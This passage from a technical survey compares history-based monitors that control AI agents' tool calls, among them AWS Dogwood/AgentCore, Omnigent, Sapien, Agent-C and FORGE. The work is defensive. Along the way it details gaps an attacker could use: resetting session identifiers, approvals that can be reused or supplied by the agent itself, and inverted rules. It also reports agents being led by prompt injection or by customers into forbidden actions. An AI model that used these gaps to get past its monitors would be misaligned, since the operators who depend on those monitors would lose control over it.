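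How fast labels spread depends on how strictly the system tracks them. *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript* (2019) measured this spread, known as label creep, in programs with known security problems. It grew steadily in most of them and peaked at an average of 20%, which the paper describes as low and attributes to the study's narrowly targeted policies. Stricter tracking caused more creep and could cause false alarms. In one example, the stricter tracker would have flagged a line of code because an attacker could affect whether it ran, even though the attacker could not affect the value it used.

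*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates the problem for groups of AI agents. The simulation spread tasks of 20 tool calls over several agents and measured the share of calls that introduced a "sensitive" label or ran under one. With five agents and four sensitive calls, routing all messages through a central agent raised that share by about 5 percentage points over an ideal layout, in which each agent communicates directly with the agents whose results it needs. Labels spread less when there were more agents, and when only a few agents had the sensitive tools. However, more agents also meant more connections to monitor, and even the ideal layout couldn't stop labels from spreading. The simulation used no language models, and a monitor wouldn't necessarily refuse a call made under a sensitive label, so the figures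 help compare layouts but don't show how much work real agents would lose.

### Programs that lost rights halfway through

LOMAC, a Linux add-on from around 2000, is a well-documented case of this in practice. It applied the low-water-mark rule, which lowers a program's trust level when the program reads less trusted data. It had only two levels, "high" for system files and "low" for users' files and anything from the network.

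Its developer described an early failure in a mailing-list post, Fraser (2000), *LWM (Was RFC: Requirements...)*. Linux users often type `ps auxw | less`, which sends a list of running programs from `ps` to `less` for display. Both programs and the channel between them started at the high level. While collecting the list, `ps` read some low-level system information and dropped to the low level. It could then no longer write to the high-level channel, so `less` displayed nothing. Fraser saw this many times. The fix was to treat all the programs in such a command as a unit, so that they dropped together and could still exchange data. That worked for commands that users typed but caused problems for some scheduled jobs.

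Software often can't cope with losing a right in the middle of a task. Sze, Mital and Sekar (2014), in *Towards more usable information flow policies for contemporary operating systems*, note that most programs can handle a refusal when they open a file, but not when they are already writing to it. They may crash or leave a half-written file behind. Sze and colleagues' solution moves the refusal earlier, to a point where the program can handle it. According to the project page *Self-revocation Free Downgrading (SRFD)*, from Stony Brook University's Secure Systems Lab, the system refuses to let a program open a low-level file if reading it would take away rights the program is still using.

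Kravchenko and colleagues also warn the agent before the loss. If a call would narrow the session's label, their monitor holds the call until the agent explicitly accepts the restriction. An agent that accepts too readily becomes less useful but gains no rights.

History-based restrictions don't always get in the way. *LOMAC* (Fraser, 2001) reports that the chief scientist at Fraser's laboratory ran LOMAC on a workstation to test it in normal use, but had to turn it off while Fraser fixed a serious bug. Fraser then reinstalled it and forgot to tell the scientist, an expert user, who didn't notice for 11 days. This is one person who used the machine lightly, but the design makes the result plausible. LOMAC's two levels roughly followed the existing Linux division between the administrator's files and everyone else's, so Linux would have refused ordinary users most of what LOMAC did anyway.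 An earlier version with three levels protected more files but was more noticeable, because users had to run separate text editors for files at different levels.

### Giving rights back

Abadi and Fournet included two ways to restore rights. With "Grant", trusted code turns on extra rights for one block of work, then gives them up. With "Accept", it runs less trusted code, checks the result and then takes back its earlier rights. In the first example, the library could call m, check that s still names a temporary file, and restore its right to delete. Code can never restore more than its own static rights, and the operator can rule out restoration for particular permissions. Abadi and Fournet also saw a benefit in making restoration explicit, because auditors then know where to look and whom to blame if something goes wrong.

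The new risk is that the check may be missing or inadequate. Pistoia and colleagues describe a library that uses its own rights to write to a log file but lets any caller set the file's name, so an untrusted caller can name a password file and have the library overwrite it. Restoring rights can also become routine. Abadi and Fournet show that putting an "Accept" around every call to less trusted code brings back stack inspection's behaviour, along with the gap their model was meant to close.

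LOMAC never raised a program's level, so it needed permanent exceptions. The program that keeps the system log has to read messages from low-level programs and write them to a high-level file, which LOMAC was built to prevent. Fraser put this program and the one administrators use to log in remotely on a short list of trusted programs that never lose their level. If an attacker took over one of these while it ran at the high level, LOMAC would not stop it from damaging the system.

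Declassification relaxes the label on data. For example, a company might remove the names from a confidential report and then allow anyone to read it. The corresponding step for untrusted data is usually called endorsement, and it raises the data's trust level after a check. An attacker may be able to trigger these changes, for instance with a web page that instructs an agent to mark the page as trusted. *Polymorphic Relaxed Noninterference* (2019) describes an older defence, robust declassification, which limits who can declassify data and prevents conditions an attacker can affect from triggering it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal language for AI agents, has a similar safeguard. If untrusted data led the program to the endorsement step, the step runs but the data it was meant to endorse stays untrusted.

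Kravchenko and colleagues let a person, a fixed rule or another model approve a single call with its exact arguments. The approval doesn't change the session's label, so the next call of the same kind needs its own approval. A mistaken approval therefore permits only that call.

They also let an agent start a temporary branch, a copy of the session that can read untrusted data and lose rights without affecting the original. A support agent might read a public bug report in a branch, which may return only a ticket number, a severity and a component from fixed lists. The system then discards the rest of the branch's transcript. The original session never receives the report's text, so instructions hidden in the report can't reach it. The hidden instructions could still cause the branch to report a critical bug as minor, so the operator has to decide whether to trust the answer. Discarding a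 branch doesn't undo anything it did outside the session, such as sending an email.

In Kravchenko and colleagues' tests on simulated office tasks, an agent running on the model GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of the tasks when all these remedies were available. It completed 56.5% without branches and 35.0% without the monitor's suggestions for clearing a refusal. No attack succeeded in any of the three set-ups. The test suite was built to stress accumulated labels and recovery, so the differences in completion rates would probably be smaller in ordinary work.

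### Tracking causes instead of order

Pistoia and colleagues wanted to prevent unnecessary losses of permissions. Their information-based access control attaches permissions to each value in a program, based on the code that influenced it. When the program tries to open a file, the platform checks the code on the stack, as before, and the permissions of the values the operation uses. If a plug-in chose the file name, the name carries the plug-in's limited permissions and the platform refuses. If G only printed a greeting, the file name carries F's permissions and the platform allows the operation, whichever of the two came first.

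It is hard to work out what influenced what. Suppose a program sets *x* to 1 if a plug-in's answer is "yes" and leaves it at 0 otherwise. The plug-in has influenced *x* even when the answer is "no". To catch this, the platform has to account for what the program would have written in the branch it didn't take. Pistoia and colleagues would do this by analysing the code, but the analysis has to err on the side of assuming too much influence, so it can bring back some false alarms. They had built only part of the system when they published.

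Any message in a language model's context might have influenced its output. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) takes the cautious approach of giving each output the labels of everything the model received, but concedes that this may be too strict. It also describes a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that estimates which messages influenced a response, then generates the response again from those messages alone. If the estimate leaves out a message that mattered, the user may get a worse answer.

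Tracking causes also changes what people can dispute. Under the history model, an auditor can check from a log whether G ran before F opened the file. Under information-based access control, the auditor has to check whether G influenced the file name, and the answer depends on an analysis that may be wrong. F's developer gets fewer unreasonable refusals, but each refusal is harder to verify.

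## How do deployed agent policies use session history, and what do they give up?

Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs a monitor for AI agents that accepts both stateless and history-dependent rules. Operators write stateless rules in Cedar, a policy language that AWS developed, and can check them with automated proofs. Rules about earlier actions require Dogwood, a newer language built on Cedar that AWS released in August 2026. Every valid Cedar rule is also a valid Dogwood rule, but operators lose the automated proofs for any rule that uses history. Because the two languages are otherwise so similar, comparing them shows fairly clearly what an operator loses by adding memory.

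The monitor is part of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents. Agents send their tool calls through a gateway, where a policy engine allows or refuses each call before the tool runs. The engine allows a call only if a `permit` rule covers it and no `forbid` rule does.

### What Cedar can prove

A Cedar rule applies based on who is asking, what action they want and what the action would affect. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, Cedar returns the same answer to the same request regardless of what happened earlier or the order in which the rules ran.

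A program can therefore turn a set of rules into a logical formula that describes every request the rules allow. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* presents an open-source toolkit that does this and passes the formula to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. To compare two sets of rules, the solver looks for a request that one set allows and the other refuses. If it proves that no such request exists, the sets are equivalent.

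AWS gives the example of a photo-sharing site. The original rule lets users view photos they own and anyone's public image files. A developer splits it into three shorter rules: owners may view their photos, anyone may view image files, and nobody may view private files. The toolkit reports that the new rules allow less than the original. The third rule overrides the first, so owners can no longer open their own private photos. A developer who tested only a few public photos would have missed this.

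The toolkit also finds faults within one set of rules, such as a condition that can never be true, a permit rule that a forbid rule always overrides, or an action that no one is allowed to take. AWS used Lean, a proof-checking language, to prove that the translation into formulas is correct, so a clean result covers every possible request and every reported fault is real. The toolkit can show that two versions of the photo rules differ, but not which one the developer wanted.

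InfoQ reports that Dogwood's conditions on past events don't work with these tools, and that AWS built a separate language for this reason. Dogwood first evaluates the condition on history, then puts the result into a field of the request and passes the request to Cedar for a decision. In principle, an analyst could treat that field as unknown and still prove, for example, that contractors can never sell shares, regardless of the history. But the analyst couldn't prove that no sequence of calls leads to a sale without approval, and people usually write rules about history to prevent such sequences.

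This may be a limit of today's tools more than of memory itself. Ray showed that a program can always answer some questions about caps whose totals only rise. In December 2026 AWS previewed Greenlight, a service that uses automated reasoning to enforce companies' rules for agents (Pogorelec, 2026, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*). It also looks for gaps and conflicts in the rules, including combinations of access that could lead to an unintended action (Millward, 2026, *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*). It isn't yet clear whether that analysis extends to rules about earlier actions.

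### A share sale, line by line

AWS's *Temporal policies* gives a short Dogwood rule that allows an agent to sell shares only after a matching approval.

| Part of the rule | Effect |
|---|---|
| `permit`, for the action `SellShares` | allows a sale if all the conditions below hold |
| `when temporal` | marks a condition on earlier events in the session |
| `formerly within 1h` | requires a matching event in the past hour |
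| `ApproveSale`, with `::response` | the event must be an approval call that finished successfully |
| `eventResource: resource` | the approval and the sale must concern the same resource |
| `input.stock: context.input.stock` | both must name the same stock |
| `input.shares: context.input.shares` | both must name the same number of shares |
| `output.approved: true` | the approval tool must have answered yes |

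Suppose that at 10:00 a manager approves the sale of 100 shares. The engine allows a sale of 100 shares at 10:40 but refuses a sale of 150. It also refuses a sale of 100 at 11:05 because the approval is too old. But it allows second and third sales of 100 at 10:45 and 10:50, since `formerly` checks only that the approval happened. Kaptein and colleagues' approval policy had the same weakness and no time limit.

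The operator `since within` can make an approval good for one use. In AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, a transfer is allowed only if an approval occurred in the last hour and no transfer has completed since. A transfer uses up the approval only when it completes, so two transfers in quick succession could both pass on one approval. Changing "completed" to "requested" would make the engine refuse every transfer, because the history it searches includes the current request, which would use up its own approval.

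The other two operators are `count` and `sum`. A policy can use `count` to refuse the fourth transfer in five minutes, or `sum` to refuse a transfer once the total in the window reaches a limit. AWS's example uses a limit of 3,000 and the test "greater than or equal to", so the engine refuses the third transfer of 1,000, although a person might read a cap of 3,000 as allowing exactly that much. Because `count` counts events rather than people, one manager can satisfy a rule that requires two approvals by approving twice.

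### Three transfers at once

Agents often make several calls at the same time, which matters for any rule that keeps a total. InfoQ repeats an AWS example in which an agent with a session cap of $5,000 requests three transfers of $2,000 before any of them has finished.

| Transfer | Total if the rule sums responses | Total if the rule sums requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0, allow | $2,000, allow |
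| 2 | $0, allow | $4,000, allow |
| 3 | $0, allow | $6,000, refuse |

A response is the result of a finished call, and no call has finished yet, so a rule that sums responses allows $6,000 in transfers. The two rules differ by one word and would give the same verdicts if the agent made its transfers one at a time.

Summing requests works only if the engine records each request before judging the next. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) explains that the engine handles only one authorization request per session at a time. The transfers can run in parallel, but each has to wait its turn for a verdict. AWS therefore advises operators to keep sessions narrow.

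A rule that sums requests makes the opposite error, because a requested transfer still counts toward the cap even if it bounces. Each of AWS's examples makes one of these two errors. The operator could avoid both with a ledger that reserves the money when the agent submits the request and releases it if the payment fails.

AWS's guidance conflicts on whether refused requests count toward a cap. In *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, attempts include calls that the engine refused, and a cap that sums requests counts these too. But AWS's reference documentation says the engine records a `request` event "for each authorized request" and records a refusal as an `error`. "Authorized" could mean that the engine allowed the request, or only that it considered it.

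After two allowed transfers and one refusal, the user in the example should have $1,000 of the cap left. A further $1,000 transfer passes if refused requests don't count, because the total is $5,000, but the engine refuses it if they do, because the total is then $7,000. If refused requests count, an agent that retries a $2,000 transfer every minute would also keep the total above the cap indefinitely in a five-minute window, even if no further payment went through. Until AWS clarifies whether they count, an operator can find out by sending those four transfers in a test session.

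Refusals can also trigger other rules. One of AWS's examples blocks transfers for three minutes after the engine refuses a balance lookup, on the theory that a refused call is a warning sign. But the engine records the same kind of `error` event when a tool fails, so a lookup that crashes would also block transfers. A mistaken refusal would also cause more refusals.

### Rules that differ from their descriptions

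AWS's launch post for the feature explains seven rules for an imaginary private bank. At least three of the published rules don't match their descriptions.

The clearest case is a rule meant to stop the agent from trading after 15 minutes without contact from the human adviser. The published rule permits trades *unless* the adviser has interacted with the agent in the last 15 minutes, so it would block the agent while the adviser is present and let it trade once they have left. Another rule is supposed to cap trades at $60,000 per session, but it adds up a cost field from the agent's price lookups instead of the trades themselves. A third is meant to restrict the agent to trading in the client's own portfolios, but it compares client profile numbers and doesn't check the portfolio number.

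These are teaching examples, so they don't show that any bank runs faulty rules. But AWS staff wrote them, and each is only a few lines long. If the rules had been stateless, an operator could have used the solver to check whether they ever allow the forbidden case and got an example of a request that gets through. Because the rules depend on session history, the operator needs to check whether the agent can trade 20 minutes after the adviser's last message, and the Cedar tools can't check that.

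AWS also offers a service that translates written policies into Dogwood. The service automatically checks that each rule is well formed and uses names that exist in the agent's list of tools. A person must confirm that the rule has the intended meaning, and might well overlook an "unless" clause.

Such mistakes also undermine explanations. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* claims that a reviewer can see why the engine blocked a call. With the inverted rule, a perfect log would show that the engine refused a trade because the adviser was there, and the reviewer would have to notice that the rule was wrong.

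### Testing a rule on live traffic

Operators can also test a rule before enforcing it. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a setting in which the engine evaluates a rule on real requests and records the result without acting on it. It counts how often the rule matched and how often it would have changed the verdict. According to AWS, if the second count stays at zero, enforcing the rule won't block current traffic.

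A trial is a good way to estimate false alarms, and it would probably have exposed the inverted trading rule within a day. But it tests a rule only on the requests that arrive during the trial, whereas a proof covers every possible request. Finding no false alarms also doesn't show that a rule works, because a rule that never catches anything would produce the same result.

History also makes trial results harder to interpret. A trial doesn't block any actions, so later events differ from what they would be under enforcement. Suppose a trial rule would block email after the agent opens a confidential file. The agent opens one and sends ten emails, and the log shows ten changed verdicts. Under enforcement, the agent might have stopped at the first refusal, so the ten changed verdicts may represent one interrupted task.

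The count can also be too low. The engine evaluates each trial rule with the active rules but without the other trial rules. For example, one trial rule might refuse balance lookups and another might block transfers after a refused lookup. Because the first rule's refusals don't enter the history, the transfer rule may never match. The operator would discover the combined effect only after enforcing both. A simulation that stops each session at its first changed verdict would give a more cautious estimate, though it couldn't show how the agent would have reacted.

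### What AgentCore forgets

AWS lets a condition look back no more than 24 hours, and the engine deletes older events, so an operator can't write a weekly spending cap. Prohibitions that depend on past events also expire. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* gives the example of a healthcare agent that may not call outside services for the rest of a session once it has read a patient's chart. A session ends only after 24 hours without activity, so a busy agent's session can outlast the window. Once a day has passed since the agent last read a chart, no matching event remains and the rule allows the call, although the agent may still have the patient's details in its notes.

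The window is also rolling, so money spent at 3 p.m. becomes available again at 3 p.m. the next day, not at midnight. Users therefore need to know when they made earlier payments to work out how much they can spend. According to InfoQ, AWS plans to offer calendar-based windows.

A rule may contain up to three temporal operators, and an engine may hold up to 25 temporal rules. These limits keep each rule short enough to read and restrict how much the engine searches per request, which matters because evaluation can take longer as the log grows. The policy as a whole can still be complex. AWS shows how to chain rules so that a balance lookup unlocks the transaction history, which then unlocks transfers. A full engine could contain 75 temporal operators, and a user who wants to foresee a verdict may need to know about any of them.

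The history covers one session, and the application that calls the gateway chooses the session's identifier. A new identifier starts a new count, as with the payment sessions described earlier. In its launch post, AWS describes the rules as impossible to bypass, but in the documentation it warns that a limit on the number of calls is "not a security control against a determined caller".

How well a per-session cap holds depends largely on who controls the session identifier. When an agent runs on AWS's own runtime, the identifier is in a signed token that the agent can't alter. A prompt injection therefore can't reset the cap by changing the identifier, but a user can reset it by opening another conversation. The gateway also ties each session to the caller's verified identity, so two customers who happen to choose the same identifier don't share a budget. If the operator has turned authentication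 off, they do share one, and one customer's transfers can use up the other's allowance.

AWS recommends one session per conversation, and suggests one per user for daily budgets. With a per-user session, starting a new conversation doesn't reset the history. But each request carries only one session identifier, so the spending cap and the patient-chart rule share the same history. If the session lasts all day to enforce the cap, reading a chart in the morning would block an unrelated call in the afternoon. The operator can prevent this by shortening the chart rule's window, but the rule then stops applying sooner after a chart is read.

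AWS's guidance also conflicts on requests that arrive with no identifier. According to the documentation they fail, but according to the launch post the gateway creates a new identifier with an empty history. The share-sale rule needs a past approval, so after a reset it refuses the sale, which does no harm. The patient-chart rule, however, refuses only if the history contains a reason to, so after a reset it allows a call it would have refused. Before relying on a rule like this, an operator should find out everything that can empty the history.

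When an operator adds or updates a temporal rule, AWS invalidates the engine's active sessions. The next request in each session fails with an error, and the application has to start again with an empty history. The engine therefore judges every action in a session under the same rules and never applies a new rule to events recorded for an old one. This helps auditors, but users may have to obtain approvals again in the middle of a task.

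Starting a new session when the cap changes can also weaken the protection the operator meant to strengthen. Suppose an agent has sent $4,000 under a $5,000 cap, and the operator becomes suspicious and lowers the cap to $3,000. The new session's total starts at zero, so the agent can send another $3,000. Without the change, it could have sent only $1,000 more. An operator in this position should block all transfers before changing the cap.

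### Arbitrary code and a risk score

Databricks, a data and AI company, built Omnigent, an open-source layer for controlling agents. Zaharia and colleagues instead let operators write each policy as a single ordinary function that implements both *F* and *U* in the general form.

An operator who writes policies in ordinary code can keep whatever history a rule needs. One of Omnigent's built-in policies records which documents the agent created in the session and lets it edit only those. If the agent opens a confidential file, the policy narrows to allow writing only to confidential documents, so the agent can no longer edit even a file it created itself unless that file is confidential. Zaharia and colleagues also describe a daily spending cap for each user across all their sessions, which AgentCore can apply only if those conversations share one session.

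Writing policies as arbitrary code means giving up general analysis, because no program can work out how arbitrary code will behave in every case. An operator can test a function or prove something about a particular one, but can't rely on a tool like Cedar Analysis to analyse every new function their colleagues write.

Omnigent's risk policy keeps one score per session. The operator decides how many points each type of action adds. Once the score reaches a threshold, actions such as sending email or sharing a file need the user's approval. Suppose the threshold is 10, a web search adds 4 points, a confidential document adds 6 and a routine call adds 1. An agent must then ask before sending an email if it has done one search and read one confidential document, or if it has made ten routine calls.

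Those two sessions carry very different risks. The first agent has secrets and may have read an attacker's instructions, while the second has only been busy. The score can't distinguish them because it keeps only a total, just as a set of events doesn't record their order. A user who can see the score and the list of points can still predict when the prompts will start, but to explain a particular prompt, the operator also needs a record of which actions added the points.

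### Asking instead of refusing

A mistaken prompt is less disruptive than a mistaken refusal because the user can approve the action and carry on, so a crude score is more tolerable if it only triggers a prompt. Omnigent's cost policy similarly prompts the user at a first spending threshold. At a second, it blocks only the expensive model, so the agent can continue with a cheaper one.

Approval prompts protect people only if people refuse harmful actions when asked. Zaharia and colleagues plausibly claim that people tire of these prompts, but the claim is about their own product, and they give no data on how often people read the prompts or which actions they approve. They also don't report how many prompts the risk score prevents.

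If users approve 99% of approval prompts, they may have stopped reading them, or 99% of the requests may have been fine. To tell which, an operator would need to know how often users refuse harmful requests, and could find out by occasionally inserting a harmless test request that a careful reader would reject. Suppose a user gets 50 prompts a day and one in 500 is harmful. They will see a harmful one about every ten working days, and if they approve everything from habit, the prompts won't stop it.

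A risk score can reduce the number of prompts early in a session. But once the score crosses the threshold, every email needs approval unless something lowers the score, so a long session can end with the constant prompting that the score was meant to avoid. Starting a new session for each task is one remedy, but it also discards the history behind the score.

AgentCore's engine can only allow or refuse an action, so operators who want a person to approve some actions have to use the session history. The engine refuses a large trade, the agent calls an approval tool, the approval enters the history, and the agent tries again. In AWS's bank example, each trade of $25,000 or more needs an approval that no completed trade has already used. The published rule doesn't tie the approval to a particular trade, so an approval for $30,000 of one stock would also cover $3 million of another. And if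 the agent completes a small trade first, that trade uses up the approval, and the engine refuses the trade the adviser approved.

The share-sale rule has the reverse problem. It ties the approval to a stock and a number of shares but lets the agent reuse it. A sound rule should tie each approval to a specific action and let it be used only once. It should also look for the approval in the tool's output, as the share-sale rule does. The bank rule looks for the word "approved" in the *input* to the approval call, so an agent that can make that call itself can supply the word.

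### Letting the service choose the history

With Cedar, Dogwood and Omnigent, an operator can at least read the rule and see what it uses from the session history. AWS has begun testing a monitor that selects the history itself. AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds session-aware guardrails in gated preview* (2026), a summary of an AWS announcement of 29 November, describes two new checks, one for prompt attacks and one for security threats. The application sends its standing instructions and the earlier turns of the session, and the service picks out the parts it treats as relevant to the current turn.

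AWS hopes the checks will reduce false alarms and catch more attacks. For instance, an instruction to ignore generated files can look like an attack in isolation but is normal for a coding agent. The checks are also meant to detect attacks spread over several turns or hidden in a tool's results. The announcement includes no measurements of false alarms or missed attacks. Only selected customers in two US regions can use the preview.

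The checks run through an existing AWS interface that returns a numeric score. According to AWS's *Safeguard your agentic AI applications with the Amazon Bedrock Guardrails InvokeGuardrailChecks API*, the application sets its own threshold and decides what to do when a score exceeds it. For a suspicious tool call, it can block the call, ask the user or log the event. The operator therefore controls the response to a score but not which history the score uses. A user who had the full transcript and knew the threshold still couldn't tell which earlier turns would count against the next request.

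## How much harm do history-dependent rules stop that simpler rules miss?

In tests, several monitors that apply explicit, code-checked rules to an agent's session history stopped many harmful actions. But most of these tests compare the monitors with defences that also lack other protections, such as limits on who may receive a payment. The most direct evidence comes from *LEANGUARD*, which found 33 forbidden calls in customer-service runs without a monitor. Sixteen of them broke only rules about earlier events, so the same policy without those rules would have allowed them.

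### A rule that remembers values

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor, developed mostly at Google, for agents that handle all kinds of errands. One example is the request "refund the person who sent me money last week". An operator can't write a good rule for this in advance, because the user may next ask the same agent to summarise an inbox, and any payment would then be theft. Sapien therefore has a language model write a new policy for each task. The model normally sees only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so text that the agent reads later can't influence the policy.

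For the refund, a list of permitted tools (an allowlist) would have to include those for listing transactions and sending money, so the agent could send any amount to anyone. Fixed limits on the recipient and amount wouldn't help, because nobody knows the right values until the agent has looked up the transactions. The rule has to take those values from the session.

Sapien's policies resemble regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text, with tool calls in place of letters. A pattern can require calls in a certain order, offer a choice between them, let them repeat, or let two sequences overlap. Sapien turns the pattern into an automaton like Schneider's, except that this one also stores the results of earlier calls. A policy for the refund could have three states:

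| State | Stored values | What the monitor allows next |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | listing the transactions |
| Transactions listed | the list | one payment, if its recipient and amount appear among last week's transactions |
| Payment sent | the list | nothing more |

Suppose the list contains one payment from last week, $80 from Ana. The monitor lets the agent send Ana $80 but blocks it from sending $800 or paying anyone else. It also blocks a second payment, because the first moved the automaton to its last state. AWS's share-sale rule, by contrast, let an agent use one approval several times.

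Such a rule can still be too loose, because each of Sapien's checks covers a single argument. If Ana sent $80 and Ben sent $800, separate checks on the recipient and the amount would both allow a payment of $800 to Ana. If two people sent money, the request is also ambiguous, and Sapien then allows a refund to either.

Sometimes the monitor can't tell at first which part of the policy a call belongs to. In another example, the agent has to forward an invoice from Acme and answer a question from Bob, and both jobs start with an inbox search. After two searches, the monitor keeps two possibilities, one for each way of matching the searches to the jobs. When the agent forwards a message, the monitor discards any possibility in which that message isn't the Acme invoice. The monitor's state is therefore a set of possible positions in the automaton, each with its own stored values, and a call passes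 if at least one of them allows it.

Two other features affect the test results. If the user asks the agent to do everything on an online to-do list, the initial policy only lets the agent fetch the list, and the model then writes the rest of the policy based on the list's contents. When code can't check a condition, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document, a policy can ask a language model a yes-or-no question.

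### Assuming that the attacker controls the agent

Security tests usually plant an attack and count how often the agent carries it out. A monitor can do well on such a test simply because the model ignored the attack. Tiffany and colleagues assumed instead that the attacker already controls the agent and can make it propose any call. They asked whether the policy allows any series of calls that achieves the attacker's goal.

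They counted an attack as blocked if it needed a tool that the policy forbids completely. They counted it as successful if the policy allowed the benchmark's own attack sequence, or if another language model, given the policy and the goal, found a sequence that would get through. People decided the remaining cases. The method assumes that every language-model check inside a policy returns the answer the attacker wants, and that if any part of a policy was written from content the attacker could have changed, that part allows everything.

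These assumptions make the test hard for Sapien, but others help it: the user's request is genuine, the model that writes the first policy is uncompromised, the tools work as documented, and no call can bypass the monitor. A failed search for an attack doesn't prove that none exists, so some results depend on human judgement.

The researchers compared against an allowlist that a language model wrote for each task. On AgentDojo, they paired 97 short tasks with attacker goals to get 949 attacks. They wrote another 212 attacks for Toolathlon, which has 108 longer tasks across 32 applications.

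| Test | Model | Attacks the allowlist ruled out | Attacks Sapien ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.4% | 93.4% |
| AgentDojo | Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | 94.8% |
| AgentDojo | Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.8% | 95.2% |
| AgentDojo | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 93.2% |
| Toolathlon | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |

On AgentDojo, Sapien cut the attacks that got through by half to two-thirds, depending on the model. All four models also ran on 20 of the Toolathlon tasks, with 40 attacks. Sapien ruled out 62.5 to 85.0% of those attacks, and the allowlist ruled out 22.5 to 35.0%.

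The allowlist's poor result on Toolathlon partly reflects the choice of attacks. Toolathlon includes no attacks, so Tiffany and colleagues wrote goals that use the tools and data each task already needs, such as changing the recommendation in a summary of job interviews. An allowlist can block an attack only if the attack needs a tool that the task doesn't. A real attacker might well choose goals like these, but the size of the gap depends on how many such attacks the test includes.

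More history would probably not have stopped most of the attacks that got past Sapien. In 82.1% of them on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon, the problem was the meaning of content, such as what the agent wrote in a file or message, or instructions in a document that the user had told it to follow. One attacker goal on AgentDojo was only to make the agent output a certain sentence. This goal accounted for 36% of the successful attacks there, and a monitor of tool calls can't stop it, however much history it uses.

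### Memory or limits on arguments?

The gap between Sapien and the allowlist can't be credited to history alone. Besides ignoring earlier calls, the allowlist ignores arguments, so it can't restrict email to one address. The model that wrote Sapien's policies also got a second call to correct its draft, while the allowlist came from a single call. Tiffany and colleagues ran no test that separates the effects of these differences.

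One of their own examples shows how much a fixed limit on arguments can do. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", Sapien's policy blocks three mistakes:

| Mistake | What blocks it | Does the check need history? |
|---|---|---|
| Paying before reading the invoices | the required order of calls | yes |
| Paying a different vendor | the vendor's name, fixed in the policy | no |
| Paying an invented amount | a comparison with the invoice the agent read | yes |

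Checking the vendor's name needs no memory, and it stops an attacker who wants the money in their own account. The refund is different because the request doesn't name the recipient. History therefore helps most when the correct argument isn't in the user's request and the agent has to find it. Neither benchmark's results show how often that happens.

*LEANGUARD* offers a rough comparison with argument limits. It tested Progent, whose rules restrict individual tool calls and their arguments, on 278 customer-service tasks with each of five models. In 36 of the 1,390 runs, a call that broke LEANGUARD's rules took effect. Without any guard, this happened in 28 runs, and the difference could be due to chance. Of the 41 such calls under Progent, 23 broke a rule about earlier events.

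So argument limits did not make up for missing memory in this test. But Progent's rules came from a language model, while people had reviewed and corrected LEANGUARD's by hand. The test also counted violations of LEANGUARD's rules, so LEANGUARD was guaranteed to score zero. And Progent has some memory, since according to Tiffany and colleagues it can have a language model rewrite its rules after reading a tool's output.

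A cleaner test would take the policies that Sapien has already generated and remove only the conditions that depend on earlier calls. For the Acme invoice, the tester would keep the vendor's name and remove the comparison with the invoice. For the refund, the tester would have to choose between allowing any recipient, which misses attacks, and forbidding payments, which breaks the task. Reporting results for both versions would show how much history adds compared with each. Most of the checking is automatic, so the test should take fairly little work.

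### Comparisons with unguarded agents and other monitors

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks each tool call while the agent's model is still producing it. Agent-C is designed for rules such as "before looking up an order, the agent must have identified the customer, and the order must belong to that customer". It translates the rules and the events so far into a logical formula, and a solver checks whether the session could still comply if the call went ahead. If not, Agent-C discards the call. With an open-weight model, Agent-C rewinds to just before the call and lets the model try again. Commercial services don't give Agent-C enough access to do this, so it sends them the whole prompt again.

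Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline. They added 17 retail scenarios in which the customer tries to get something the shop's policy forbids. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in 4 of the 17 and carried out the forbidden request in 5. With Agent-C, it followed the policy in all 17. But without Agent-C, the model had the policy only as written instructions, so this result shows that enforcing rules helps, not whether remembering earlier events does.

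Kamath and colleagues also compared Agent-C with AgentSpec, another rule-based monitor. On ordinary retail tasks with Qwen3-32B, the agent complied in 84.1% of runs under AgentSpec and in 100% under Agent-C. History can't easily explain this gap, because AgentSpec can check sequences of actions too. They say AgentSpec's rules can't refer to the current contents of the systems the agent's tools use, such as the shop's order database.

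Access to current data can matter more than memory. The shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. In one scenario, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue it. Agent-C looked up the original payment method in the order database and blocked the refund. Kamath and colleagues point out that such information may not appear in the session's history. A stateless rule with access to the same database could also have blocked the refund.

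Agent-C's rules can also require a later action, such as closing a file after opening it. As Schneider's work implies, the monitor can't make the agent take that action. If the agent stops before taking a required action, Agent-C ends the session with an error. Agent-C guarantees full compliance only for sessions that end normally.

### Different rules on the same monitor

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) compares several rules on the same monitor, which removes many other differences from the comparison. The system, FORGE (earlier called PCAS), stores a session as a graph of possible causes instead of a linear log. Each event has an arrow to every later event it may have directly influenced. When an agent proposes an action, the monitor follows the arrows backwards and applies its rules to everything it reaches.

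Suppose one agent reads a confidential file while another, which has received nothing from the first, emails a customer. A linear log may list the read before the email, so a simple rule against sending email after a confidential read would block the email. The graph has no path from the file to the email, so a rule based on causal links would allow it.

The graph may add little with a single agent, because FORGE treats everything the agent has read as a possible cause of whatever it does next. Palumbo and colleagues don't report a test comparing the graph with a linear log, so the evidence doesn't show how many false alarms the graph prevents.

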